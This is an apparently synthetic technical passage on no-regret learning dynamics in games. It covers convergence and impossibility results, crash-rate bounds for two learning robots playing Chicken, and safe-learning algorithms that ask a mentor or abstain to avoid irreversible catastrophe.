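Hartline gives an example in the modified rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 for both players. The players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move. If the first player starts with rock and the second with scissors, the second switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, the second to scissors and the first back to rock. The same six pairs of moves then repeat forever.

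Play never gets any closer to a fixed strategy, but each pair comes up in a sixth of rounds in the long run, and this average is a correlated equilibrium. A player assigned paper knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal probability, so playing paper averages 0, while rock would average −2.5 and scissors −3.5.

The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves with equal probability. They would then tie in a third of the rounds and average −2, while the cycling players never tie and average 0. So in this game, settling down would hurt both players. Always playing the best reply to the last move is not a no-regret rule, because it is deterministic, so an opponent could exploit it. But neither player has any regret in this cycle, so a no-regret guarantee does not rule it out.

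### Play can only settle at a Nash equilibrium

Suppose the strategies of some no-regret agents approach fixed probabilities. Because the agents randomise independently in every round, their moves are also independent in the long-run record of play. That record must approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and a coarse correlated equilibrium with independent moves is a Nash equilibrium. No-regret play therefore settles only if the learning rules lead the agents to a Nash equilibrium.

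Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* that independent learners can produce a correlated record of play only if their strategies keep changing.

### Agents that don't know each other's payoffs

A robot's maker can watch how a rival's robot moves, but probably doesn't know how much a delay hurts the rival. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Exponential weights and regret matching are both uncoupled. Without this restriction, convergence would be easy to arrange, since every player could compute the equilibrium and move towards it.

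Their theorem covers rules that adjust strategies smoothly in continuous time, in games with a single Nash equilibrium, and requires small deviations from the equilibrium to die out exponentially. Under these conditions, for some families of games, no uncoupled rule reaches the equilibrium in every game. Such a family can consist of just one game and its slight variations. The theorem does not assume that the players are rational or even trying to improve their payoffs.

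One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players sit in a circle, each with two actions, and each wants to choose differently from the next player. In equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, only player 1's equilibrium strategy changes, because player 1 has to keep player 3 indifferent between its two actions.

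1. Suppose an uncoupled rule reaches the equilibrium in every variation of this game. It must then stand still at each equilibrium.
2. Let player 1 choose the first action with some probability y close to 1/2, while the others randomise equally. For some payoffs of player 3, this is the equilibrium, so player 1 does not move.
3. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs. It therefore does not move in the original game either, whatever y is.
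4. The same holds for each player, so a player's own deviation never produces a force that corrects it. In the matrix that describes how small deviations evolve, every diagonal entry is zero, and so the eigenvalues add up to zero.
5. Deviations die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Such eigenvalues cannot add up to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, as regret matching does. They can also reach Nash equilibria in special families of games where a player's own payoffs reveal something about the other players' payoffs, such as zero-sum games.

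Play can also settle down if players experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who do this and remember the last two rounds can find a pure Nash equilibrium in any game that has one. For example, a player can repeat its action if all players did the same thing in both rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise pick an action at random. Once a pure equilibrium has occurred twice in a row, nobody changes action again. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) restates their results on shorter memories. Remembering one round is enough in almost all two-player games, but no rule with one-round memory works in every game with two players and three actions each.

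But this search lacks the no-regret guarantee. In Chicken with L = 10, suppose the other robot alternates between going straight and yielding. The searching robot never sees the same joint action twice in a row, so it keeps picking at random and averages −2.5 per round, whereas always yielding would have averaged −0.5.

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium also takes a long time with many players. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed level of accuracy, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players, even if each has only two actions. With two players, the minimum number of rounds grows as a power of the number of actions. These limits come from how much the players must learn about each other's payoffs, so faster computers would not help.

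Letting each player anticipate where the others are heading does not help in general either. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and share a mixed equilibrium. The replicator dynamic is the continuous-time limit of exponential weights, and an anticipatory version of it can lead to that equilibrium in one game but not the other.

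### Rules that know all the payoffs

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove a limit that holds even when the players know each other's payoffs. They consider every deterministic rule that maps the players' current strategies continuously to their next ones, and ask for one whose chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play can come back to it when arbitrarily small nudges are allowed along the way.

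*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), the preprint of the same work, gives the full argument. It uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. Because the loop has a hole in the middle and the space does not, no continuous rule can draw all play onto the loop in the required way, much as nobody can continuously shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it.

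Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the theorem rules out only the strictest of several definitions of convergence. Suppose a rule moves play straight towards one chosen equilibrium on the loop, stopping early if play reaches another equilibrium. Every starting point then leads to a Nash equilibrium. The rule still fails the strictest definition, because a nudge can push play off another equilibrium, the rule then carries play to the chosen one, and further nudges can take it back around the loop.

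The game is also degenerate: its equilibria form a continuum because of numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Almost all games lack such coincidences, and Milionis and colleagues show that in those games the move-straight rule passes even the strict test. If play only has to reach an approximate equilibrium, however, the impossibility no longer depends on a coincidence and holds for a set of games of positive measure, with errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

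The theorem does not cover rules that randomise their updates or use the history of play. It covers exponential weights if the players observe exact expected payoffs. It does not cover optimistic Hedge, because that rule also uses the previous round's payoffs.

### The time it takes to find an equilibrium

The move-straight rule is flawed because somebody must find the equilibrium first. Even with two players, computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. So unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly, no rule whose steps are quick to compute can get very close to a Nash equilibrium in every game within a reasonable number of steps.

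A rule whose steps are quick to compute could still converge if it took exponentially many of them. No such rule is known to work in every game, and Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. They prove, under standard assumptions, that two families of convergent rules have steps that are too hard to compute. They say the full conjecture may be difficult to settle because the usual proof techniques treat a rule as a black box, which gives no quick way to distinguish a rule that converges from one that doesn't.

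This hardness matters for agents with thousands of possible plans, not for a game as small as Chicken.

### Why mixed equilibria repel and strict pure ones attract

A pure equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. When play is close to such an equilibrium, each player gains by moving closer to it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) prove in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that strict equilibria attract nearby play under a broad class of no-regret rules, including regret matching.

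In a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the actions it uses, so a player that drifts has no incentive to return. In Chicken, suppose the first robot goes straight slightly more often than its equilibrium rate of one time in ten. The second then does better by yielding more often, which gives the first a reason to go straight even more often, so the small deviation grows.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove a general version for potential games. In a potential game, a single function of the joint action, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. Chicken has a potential of 0 if both yield, 1 if one goes straight and −8 in a crash. If the robots go straight with probabilities x and y, the expected potential is

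x + y − 10xy.

The potential is linear in x and in y, so it has no curvature when only one robot changes its strategy. The same is true of any potential game, because expected payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. The curvatures along the individual players' directions therefore add up to zero, so unless the surface is completely flat, it curves upwards in some joint direction and downwards in another, forming a saddle. At x = y = 0.1, the potential rises by 10d² if one robot raises its probability by d and the other lowers its own by d, and falls by 10d² if both raise theirs by d. Exponential weights with small steps climbs the potential, so nearly every small disturbance pushes the robots' probabilities in opposite directions, towards one of the pure equilibria. The learning rule and the starting point determine which one they reach.

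In zero-sum games, by contrast, the players tend to circle a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one otherwise. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time, so the logarithms of their odds of showing heads, u and v, are both 0. Near the equilibrium, one round of exponential weights with learning rate η changes u to u + ηv and v to v − ηu. In continuous time, the point (u, v) would trace a circle. But each discrete step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle, which multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per round and doubles in about 140 rounds.

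An optimistic rule, which counts the latest payoffs twice, corrects for the overshoot. In the same example, it shrinks the distance by 0.5% per round. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same contrast holds for many rules and with more than two players. In harmonic games, the players' interests conflict, and at every joint action a weighted sum of what all the players would gain or lose by switching alone is zero. Optimistic rules approach a Nash equilibrium at a geometric rate in these games, while plain rules move away from it at a geometric rate in those where payoffs come from separate two-player interactions.

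### Two players with an optimistic rule

Optimism does not make play settle in every game, but Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues show that something useful happens in two-player games even when it doesn't. They study optimistic mirror descent, a family of rules in which each player shifts its strategy towards the actions that pay best, using the last round's payoffs as a forecast. If both players use such a rule with a small enough learning rate, then after enough rounds at least one of two things is true:

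- in some round, the players came within ε of a Nash equilibrium, so that neither could have gained more than ε by switching;
- their record is a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, in which any player who committed to a fixed action would lose by at least a certain margin.

The margin depends on ε, and so does the number of rounds, but only polynomially.

The proof relies on a negative term in the regret bound for optimistic rules. This term grows in size whenever a player's strategy changes. While the players are far from any Nash equilibrium, their strategies must keep changing, and this term soon outweighs the rest of the bound. Both players' total regret then falls steadily below zero, which means that every fixed action would have done clearly worse than what they played. But the players' regrets in a zero-sum game cannot sum to less than zero, so play must come close to a Nash equilibrium.

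Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that cycling may be a feature of learning in games rather than a defect. The modified rock-paper-scissors game supports this, since the cycling players avoid every tie and each has a regret of −2 per round. But their theorem is less informative about how well the players do. A strong coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees that a player would do worse by committing to a fixed action, but both players may still be doing badly.

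Even under this result, the players may come close to a Nash equilibrium in one round and then move away from it. The proof does not work for three or more players, and it requires a smoothness condition that optimistic gradient methods satisfy but Optimistic Hedge does not.

### Chaos without regret

Piliouras and colleagues show that even a stricter standard of regret doesn't guarantee orderly play. In their example, six agents with two actions each follow the replicator dynamic, and each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with the others. Their average swap regret falls like 1/n, the best rate possible, so the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium quickly. Each agent's average strategy also converges to its part in a Nash equilibrium. But the strategies themselves move chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow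 exponentially.

The example couples three agents whose replicator dynamic was already known to be chaotic to three exact copies of them. Each agent has only two actions, so controlling its external regret also controls its swap regret.

The chaos occurs only if play starts perfectly symmetric, with each agent playing exactly like its copy. Agents with randomly chosen initial probabilities would almost never start that way. In simulations, a tiny asymmetry grew until play left the chaotic region and entered a cycle. Starting points that were almost identical ended up in different cycles, depending on the exact disturbance. So I don't expect real agents to remain in this particular chaos, but their eventual behaviour would be hardly any easier to predict.

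Other evidence suggests that disorder also occurs outside such constructions. Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies in which chaos is typical in general-sum games, and a proof that the replicator dynamic can follow arbitrarily complex paths even with two agents.

### Where play does settle

The table lists the main classes of games with positive results. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly deleting any action that is always worse than another leaves a single outcome.

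| Games | Learning rule | What approaches Nash equilibrium | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Optimistic exponential weights | Current strategies, at a geometric rate | Suitable step size; a unique equilibrium | Earlier work cited by Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
| Harmonic | Many optimistic rules | Current strategies, at a geometric rate | Small constant step size; mild regularity | Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
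| Two-player potential or dominance-solvable | Regret matching and similar rules | The record of play | Players with positive regrets choose among the actions they regret not playing | Viossat and Zapechelnyuk |
| Symmetric, two players with two actions | Exponential weights | Current strategies | Same step size for both, and in some cases a small one | Wang and colleagues |

The result for potential games is about the record of play, which may approach the set of Nash equilibria without approaching any single one. But if the record does approach a single pure equilibrium, play itself has also settled, in the sense that the players chose the same joint action in nearly every round.

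Even in potential games, play can fail to converge if agents learn too fast. Consider traffic in which a very large number of drivers choose between routes. The potential has essentially one optimum, and cautious learners approach it. If drivers react strongly to delays, too many switch at once, the other route becomes congested and they switch back. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this switching can become chaotic. The standard convergence proofs assume learning steps so small that, in a large network, drivers hardly respond to delays.

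### Forecasting the next round

A long-run average can be enough to set an insurance premium for the delivery robots, but not to decide whether to send one out this morning. If 1% of a thousand meetings end in a crash, the ten crashes may be spread over the whole period or fall on ten consecutive mornings, and the record is equally far from equilibrium either way. The long-run average is also irrelevant if the first crash is bad enough to end the meetings.

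Play that doesn't settle can still be predictable. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, an observer who has noticed the pattern can name the next pair of moves every time, while one who knows only the averages has a one-in-six chance. But in a chaotic game, even an observer who knows the learning rules can forecast only a short way ahead, because any error in measuring the current strategies soon grows large.

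An analyst who knows the payoffs can sometimes use sink equilibria to predict which outcomes play will keep returning to, even without knowing which comes next. A sink equilibrium is a set of joint actions that players cannot leave by switching, one at a time, to actions that give them a higher payoff. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the six pairs without a tie form the only such set, and in Chicken each pure equilibrium is a sink equilibrium by itself. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) describes work by Biggar and Shames that uses these sets to characterise where the replicator dynamic ends up.

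When two robots run exponential weights, their current weights give the exact probability of a crash at the next meeting. A firm that operates both robots can read those weights. If rival firms operate them, each firm sees only the other robot's moves and has to estimate from those how likely that robot is to go straight next time.

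## How many crashes do the guarantees allow in Chicken?

Two robots with vanishing regret can still crash, but the equilibrium conditions limit how often. The limit comes from comparing what each robot earned with what it would have earned by yielding every morning.

### The cap

Over a long record, let c be the share of mornings with a crash. Let w₁ be the share on which the first robot wins alone, by going straight while the second yields, and w₂ the share on which the second wins alone. If the first robot had always yielded, against the same moves by the second, two kinds of morning would have gone differently:

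- on each morning with a crash, it would have lost 1 instead of L, a gain of L − 1;
- on each morning that it won alone, it would have earned 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1.

If the robot has no regret, the gains cannot exceed the losses, so

w₁ ≥ (L − 1) × c.

With L = 10, a robot must win alone at least nine times for every crash. The same holds for the second robot. The three shares cannot add up to more than 1, so

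1 ≥ c + w₁ + w₂ ≥ c + 2(L − 1)c = (2L − 1)c.

The robots can therefore crash on at most 1/(2L − 1) of mornings in the long run. For L = 10 this is 1/19, or 5.3%, compared with 1% in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues give the same inequalities for the correlated equilibria of symmetric games like Chicken. When each player has two actions, these are also the coarse correlated equilibria.

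A firm that knows only that its own robot has no regret gets a weaker guarantee. c + w₁ cannot exceed 1, so the crash share is at most 1/L, or 10%. Suppose the other robot goes straight on one morning in ten at random, and the firm's robot always goes straight. They crash on 10% of mornings, and the firm's robot has no regret, because always yielding would have earned the same −0.1 per round. If the other robot also has no regret, the cap falls to 1/19, or about 5.3%.

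An insurer could use the inequalities to check accident logs for regret. A robot that has crashed 30 times in 1,000 meetings should have won alone at least 270 times, and any shortfall counts as regret. If two robots crash in 10% of their meetings, at least one of them must have an average regret of 0.45 or more, regardless of how the other meetings turn out.

### Other payoffs

The derivation uses only two differences between payoffs. Suppose winning pays T, both yielding pays R, yielding alone pays S and a crash pays P, with T > R > S > P. Yielding instead of crashing gains S − P, and yielding instead of winning alone loses T − R. The cap is then

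(T − R) / (T − R + 2(S − P)).

The payoffs used so far, 1, 0, −1 and −L, give 1/(2L − 1) again. If the payoff for winning were 5 instead of 1, with L = 10 and the other payoffs unchanged, the cap would be 5/23, or about 22%. The guarantees thus allow more crashes when the prize is more valuable, even if each crash is as harmful as before.

The robots may also have different crash costs, L₁ and L₂. The first robot must then win alone at least L₁ − 1 times per crash and the second at least L₂ − 1 times, so the cap becomes 1/(L₁ + L₂ − 1). If a sturdy robot with a crash cost of 10 meets a fragile one with a crash cost of 1,000, they can crash on at most one morning in 1,009, mostly because of the fragile robot's no-regret guarantee. Two sturdy robots could crash on as many as one morning in 19.

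### The damage does not shrink

At the cap, each robot's expected crash damage per round is L/(2L − 1). This is 0.53 when L = 10 and 0.5003 when L = 1,000, and it never falls below one half. In the mixed equilibrium, the expected damage is 1/L, which goes to zero as crashes get worse. When L = 1,000, the cap allows about 500 times as many crashes as the mixed equilibrium produces.

Making crashes more harmful makes them rarer in the worst case but does not reduce the expected harm. A robot can tolerate a crash with a payoff of −1,000 if it wins 999 times for each crash. Two robots can take turns winning often enough for both to tolerate such crashes.

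A common way of comparing equilibria hides this difference. In *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, Monnot and Piliouras use earlier work to show that in two-player, two-action games with nonnegative costs, the players' total cost in the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is at most twice that in the worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, each robot's cost can be measured as the shortfall from the best payoff of 1. With L = 10, a robot's average cost is 1.53 at the cap and 1.1 in the mixed equilibrium, a ratio of about 1.4. With L = 1,000, the ratio is only 1.5, although there are 500 times as many crashes at the cap as in the mixed equilibrium. Most of the cost in both equilibria comes from not winning, rather than from crashing.

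### Where the cap lies among the equilibria

One equilibrium has a crash rate equal to the cap. In it, a faulty traffic light shows green to both robots on one morning in 19 and to only one robot on the other 18, favouring each equally often. Neither robot can gain by disobeying the light. A robot that sees green knows that the other also has green with probability 1/10, which makes going straight and yielding equally good. A robot that sees red knows that the other will go straight, so it does better to yield.

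Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, shows that in games like Chicken the correlated equilibria form a solid with five corners, and gives a formula for each. With L = 10 the corners are:

| Equilibrium | Crash | First wins alone | Second wins alone | Both yield | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot always goes straight, second yields | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 |
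| Second robot always goes straight, first yields | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | −1, 1 |
| Light that shows red to both on 9 mornings in 11 | 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 0, 0 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | −0.1, −0.1 |
| Faulty light | 5.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 0 | −0.53, −0.53 |

Every other correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of these five, and its crash rate is the same weighted average of theirs. Three of the five have no crashes. Long-run play with a crash rate above 1% must give some weight to the faulty light.

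### Algorithms that reach the cap

The regret theorems show that the record of play ends up somewhere in this solid. Conversely, for every coarse correlated equilibrium, Monnot and Piliouras construct no-regret algorithms that produce it. For the faulty light, the construction works as follows.

1. Write a script of 19 mornings whose outcomes have the right frequencies: nine on which the first robot wins, nine on which the second wins, and one crash.
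2. Give both robots the script. Each plays its part and starts again from the top after every nineteenth morning.
3. If either robot departs from the script, the other drops it for good and switches to an ordinary no-regret rule, such as regret matching.

While both follow the script, each robot loses 10 points every 19 mornings. Always yielding would also have lost 10, since the other robot goes straight on ten of those mornings, and always going straight would have lost 91. So neither robot has any regret at the end of a cycle, and regret can build up for at most 18 mornings in between. If the opponent departs from the script, the robot switches to the ordinary rule, whose guarantee applies from then on. The algorithm therefore has vanishing regret against every opponent, as the definition requires, even though it is deterministic as long as nobody deviates.

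Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove a more general version for two players, in which each player can be held to a different standard of regret. In their construction, both players know the target distribution, or one communicates it through its opening moves. They then follow scripts that gradually lengthen, so that the frequencies of play get closer to the target. Each player tolerates a number of violations that shrinks to zero as a share of all rounds, and switches to ordinary learning if there are more.

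These algorithms are extremely contrived. Rival firms would have to agree on a script that includes a deliberate collision every nineteenth morning and program their robots to follow it. No firm has a reason to do this. The same method could also make the robots obey a working traffic light, and Brown and colleagues point out that it can select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

The no-regret property alone can't guarantee a cap on crashes below 1/19, because this pair of no-regret agents reaches 1/19. Proving a lower cap requires some other property of the learning rules, such as how they start or how they adjust.

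A stricter standard of regret would also rule out the script if it included the right alternatives. Swap regret rules out no further outcomes when there are only two actions. But a robot that followed the script except to yield on every nineteenth morning, when the crash occurs, would gain 9 points per cycle and lose nothing. If the designer includes that plan when measuring the robot's regret, following the script gives a regret of 9/19, or about 0.47, per round. The agents can keep crashing at this rate only if they never compare their record with a plan that treats the crash days differently.

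### The allowance over a limited time

The cap of 1/19 applies once regret has vanished. Over a limited number of rounds, each robot may still have some average regret, at most e, say. Its solo wins then need only satisfy w₁ ≥ (L − 1)c − e. Adding the two conditions as before gives

c ≤ (1 + 2e) / (2L − 1).

In Chicken, Hartline's bound for exponential weights is e = 2(L + 1)√((ln 2)/n). Over 10,000 meetings with L = 10, this raises the cap to 7.2%. The table shows the corresponding expected number of crashes for different values of L.

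| Crash cost L | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Long-run cap | Cap with the exponential-weights bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 526 | about 720 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | about 220 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 | about 170 |

If the robots see only the payoffs of their own actions, the weaker bound for that case allows about 880 crashes with L = 10.

With L = 1,000, nearly the whole allowance comes from regret that has not yet vanished. Payoffs range over about 1,000 points, so the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds is still 16.7 per round. As L grows, the number of crashes allowed over n rounds approaches

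2√(n ln 2), or about 1.7√n,

and L no longer appears in the formula. For 10,000 meetings this is 167 crashes, whether a crash costs a thousand or a billion.

This is because the designer has to divide the learning rate by the payoff range to keep the guarantee, so a rule built for worse crashes reacts less to each point lost. With L = 1,000 and a learning rate tuned for 10,000 rounds, a robot that starts out going straight half the time lowers this to 49.8% after the other robot first goes straight. With L = 1,000,000, the change would be practically the same. However bad a crash is, the robot learns to yield after about the same number of mornings on which the other robot goes straight.

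The allowance shrinks slowly relative to the number of meetings. The regret term falls below the long-run cap only after about 11(L + 1)² meetings. For L = 10, this is about 1,300 meetings. For L = 1,000, it is 11 million, or 30,000 years of daily meetings. On any realistic timescale, the guarantee therefore permits a much higher crash rate than the long-run cap of one in 1,999 meetings.

Under Soleymani and Piliouras's faster, constant-regret learning rule, the number of crashes allowed beyond the long-run cap does not grow with time. For large L, it is at most about 370. This holds only if both robots use that rule and observe each other's exact probabilities.

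All these numbers are upper limits. The robots would reach them only if both had the largest regret the theorem permits and they never both yielded on the same morning. How often robots with ordinary learning rules crash depends on the rules and on where the robots start.

### A crash that ends the game

The example so far assumes that the robots can keep driving after every crash. A no-regret robot can accept one crash in nineteen mornings because it wins on nine of the others. If a crash wrecks the robot, it never gets the later wins that would offset the crash. Hartline notes that the classical model of online learning is stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. A fatal crash violates this assumption because it changes the payoffs in every later round.

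Small crash rates add up over repeated meetings. If the robots draw their moves from the mixed equilibrium every morning, they have a 37% chance of getting through 100 meetings without a crash. If they obey the faulty light, with its colours drawn at random each morning, the chance is below 0.5%.

Setting L high enough to cover everything that a wrecked robot would lose would not guarantee that a fatal crash is unlikely. For that, the expected number of crashes over the whole period has to be far below one, and the allowance for exponential weights never drops below 1.7√n crashes, which is more than one even for a single round. Average regret can vanish while the number of crashes grows forever. Two robots that both start out going straight half the time also have a one-in-four chance of crashing on the first morning, before they have learned anything.

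Another response is to restart the comparison after each mistake and ask only whether the agent does as well as possible from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the flaw in this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent in Hell has no regret by the restarted standard, since all its actions are now equally bad, and the same is true of a wrecked robot.

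The example also shows why an agent needs some outside information. An agent that knows nothing about the two actions can only guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess. An agent using exponential weights or a similar rule learns from the outcomes of all its actions, or tries them all, and neither approach works when a single bad outcome is irreversible. Researchers have therefore added other sources of information, such as a mentor the agent can ask.

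### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, where catastrophe means any irreparable harm. The probability of surviving all n rounds is the product of these payoffs. The agent can ask a mentor for help, and its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own on the same sequence of situations. The aim is for total regret to go to zero as n grows, which is much stricter than requiring average regret per round to go to zero. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also go to zero.

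The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To apply those answers to new situations, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation: using the mentor's action for one situation in another a distance D away adds at most λD to the risk, for some constant λ.

Plaut and colleagues prove that these assumptions alone are not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the situations are points on a line, divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the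 agent has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds only a tiny risk, but if there are also far fewer sections than rounds, the risks add up until a catastrophe is nearly certain.

The agent needs some prior knowledge of the mentor's policy, so Plaut and colleagues assume that this policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. They measure simplicity by the Littlestone dimension or the VC dimension, which are standard ways to quantify how freely the policies in a set can assign actions to situations. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also arise with some randomness, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly.

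Their algorithm combines exponential weights with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. Run exponential weights over a finite set of candidate policies, and draw one of them in each round.
2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway, and lower the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Otherwise, look up the action that the drawn policy proposes. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked because it was unsure and the mentor chose that action.
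4. If that situation is close enough, take the action. If not, ask the mentor and remember the answer.

Exponential weights and the distance test limit, respectively, the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. If a single number describes each situation and there are a million rounds, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent departs from the mentor's choice about 100 times. Each departure adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%. The agent also asks the mentor about 100,000 questions.

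If d numbers describe each situation, the regret shrinks like n^(−1/(2d+1)) and the number of questions grows like n^((4d+1)/(4d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten numbers, the same million rounds would take about 720,000 questions, and the bound on the added risk would be about one half. So the guarantee is meaningful mainly for agents that can describe their situation with very few numbers.

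An agent should also do useful work, since a robot that never leaves the depot avoids catastrophe too. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues add ordinary rewards and let the agent's actions determine which situations it faces next. Some situations are traps that the agent can never leave, and nobody resets it. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, on the mentor's own path, minus the agent's total reward. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore has almost the largest possible regret.

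The proof uses the agent's chance of survival to bound the reward it loses. If the total chance of being thrown off the mentor's path over n rounds is δ, the agent loses at most about δ × n, because each round's reward is at most 1. When δ goes to zero, the average loss per round does too. Total regret and the number of questions then both grow no faster than n^((2d+1)/(2d+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is how many numbers describe each situation. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 when d is 1 and 530,000 when d is 10. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when d is large, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must measure the similarity between situations perfectly, observe everything that matters and know the set of possible policies. One of its steps also takes a lot of computation.

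For robots at a narrow gap, the choice of mentor matters even more. The agent is guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, but the mentor may not be good. If both firms' mentors tend to barge through, their robots will learn to crash. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent if no such mentor exists. The 2025 result also assumes fixed rules for how one situation leads to the next. A rival robot that is still learning changes those rules, unless the agent can observe everything about the rival that affects its next move.

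### Holding back without a mentor

A mentor may not be available when two robots meet. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and the reward for acting changes by at most λ per unit of distance from them.

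Liaw and Plaut first show that the agent needs to be cautious. If the situations vary so widely that their average distance from the familiar is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Many standard learning rules make this mistake by trying every action once at the start.

A cautious algorithm cannot always succeed either. Suppose there are n rounds, and every situation the agent faces is at distance n from familiar ones. Acting earns 1 everywhere in a good world, but 1 − λn at that distance in a bad one. An agent that acts even once loses λn − 1 in the bad world, and an agent that never acts misses out on a total of n in the good one. So every algorithm's regret grows linearly with n in at least one of the two worlds.

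They also give an algorithm between these extremes, which always abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar situations. The region's radius grows like the logarithm of n. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there is harmful. If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero. As with the mentor algorithms, learning slows sharply when a situation takes many numbers to describe.

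In Chicken, yielding resembles abstaining because a robot that yields cannot crash. But yielding does not earn a fixed 0, since the robot loses 1 whenever the other goes straight. If the other robot is also learning, its moves are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. A no-regret opponent of a robot that always yields will learn to go straight almost every morning.

Liaw and Plaut's definition of an irreparable loss also depends on the number of rounds. A loss of n in one round is irreparable in a run of n rounds, but any given loss is reparable if the run is long enough. Their algorithm relies on this when it explores the trusted region, where it accepts losses that are bad but not irreparable. For cases where a single collision would destroy a robot, they suggest a different model, with trap states that the agent can never leave.

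## Which outcome do particular learning rules reach in Chicken?

The no-regret property allows anything from no crashes to one crash in nineteen mornings. Where two robots end up in that range depends on their learning rule and their starting probabilities. Wang and colleagues worked out the outcome for exponential weights in every symmetric game with two players and two actions.

They assume that both robots use the same constant step size η and that each sees the other's exact probability of going straight. Call these probabilities x and y. Against the second robot, going straight earns 1 − Ly more on average than yielding. Exponential weights turns this difference into a change in the log-odds of going straight, ln(x/(1 − x)). In each round,

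- the first robot's log-odds change by η(1 − Ly);
- the second robot's log-odds change by η(1 − Lx).

In Chicken, the theorem has two cases:

- If the robots start with different probabilities, the one that is likelier to go straight at the start ends up always going straight, and the other always yields. This holds for any step size.
- If they start with the same probability and η is below 8/L, both approach the mixed equilibrium. Each goes straight with probability 1/L, so they keep crashing at a rate of 1/L².

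The theorem leaves out starting probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, because the rule never changes those.

### A worked run

Let L = 10 and η = 0.1. The table shows one pair that starts at 50% and 40%, and another in which both start at 50%.

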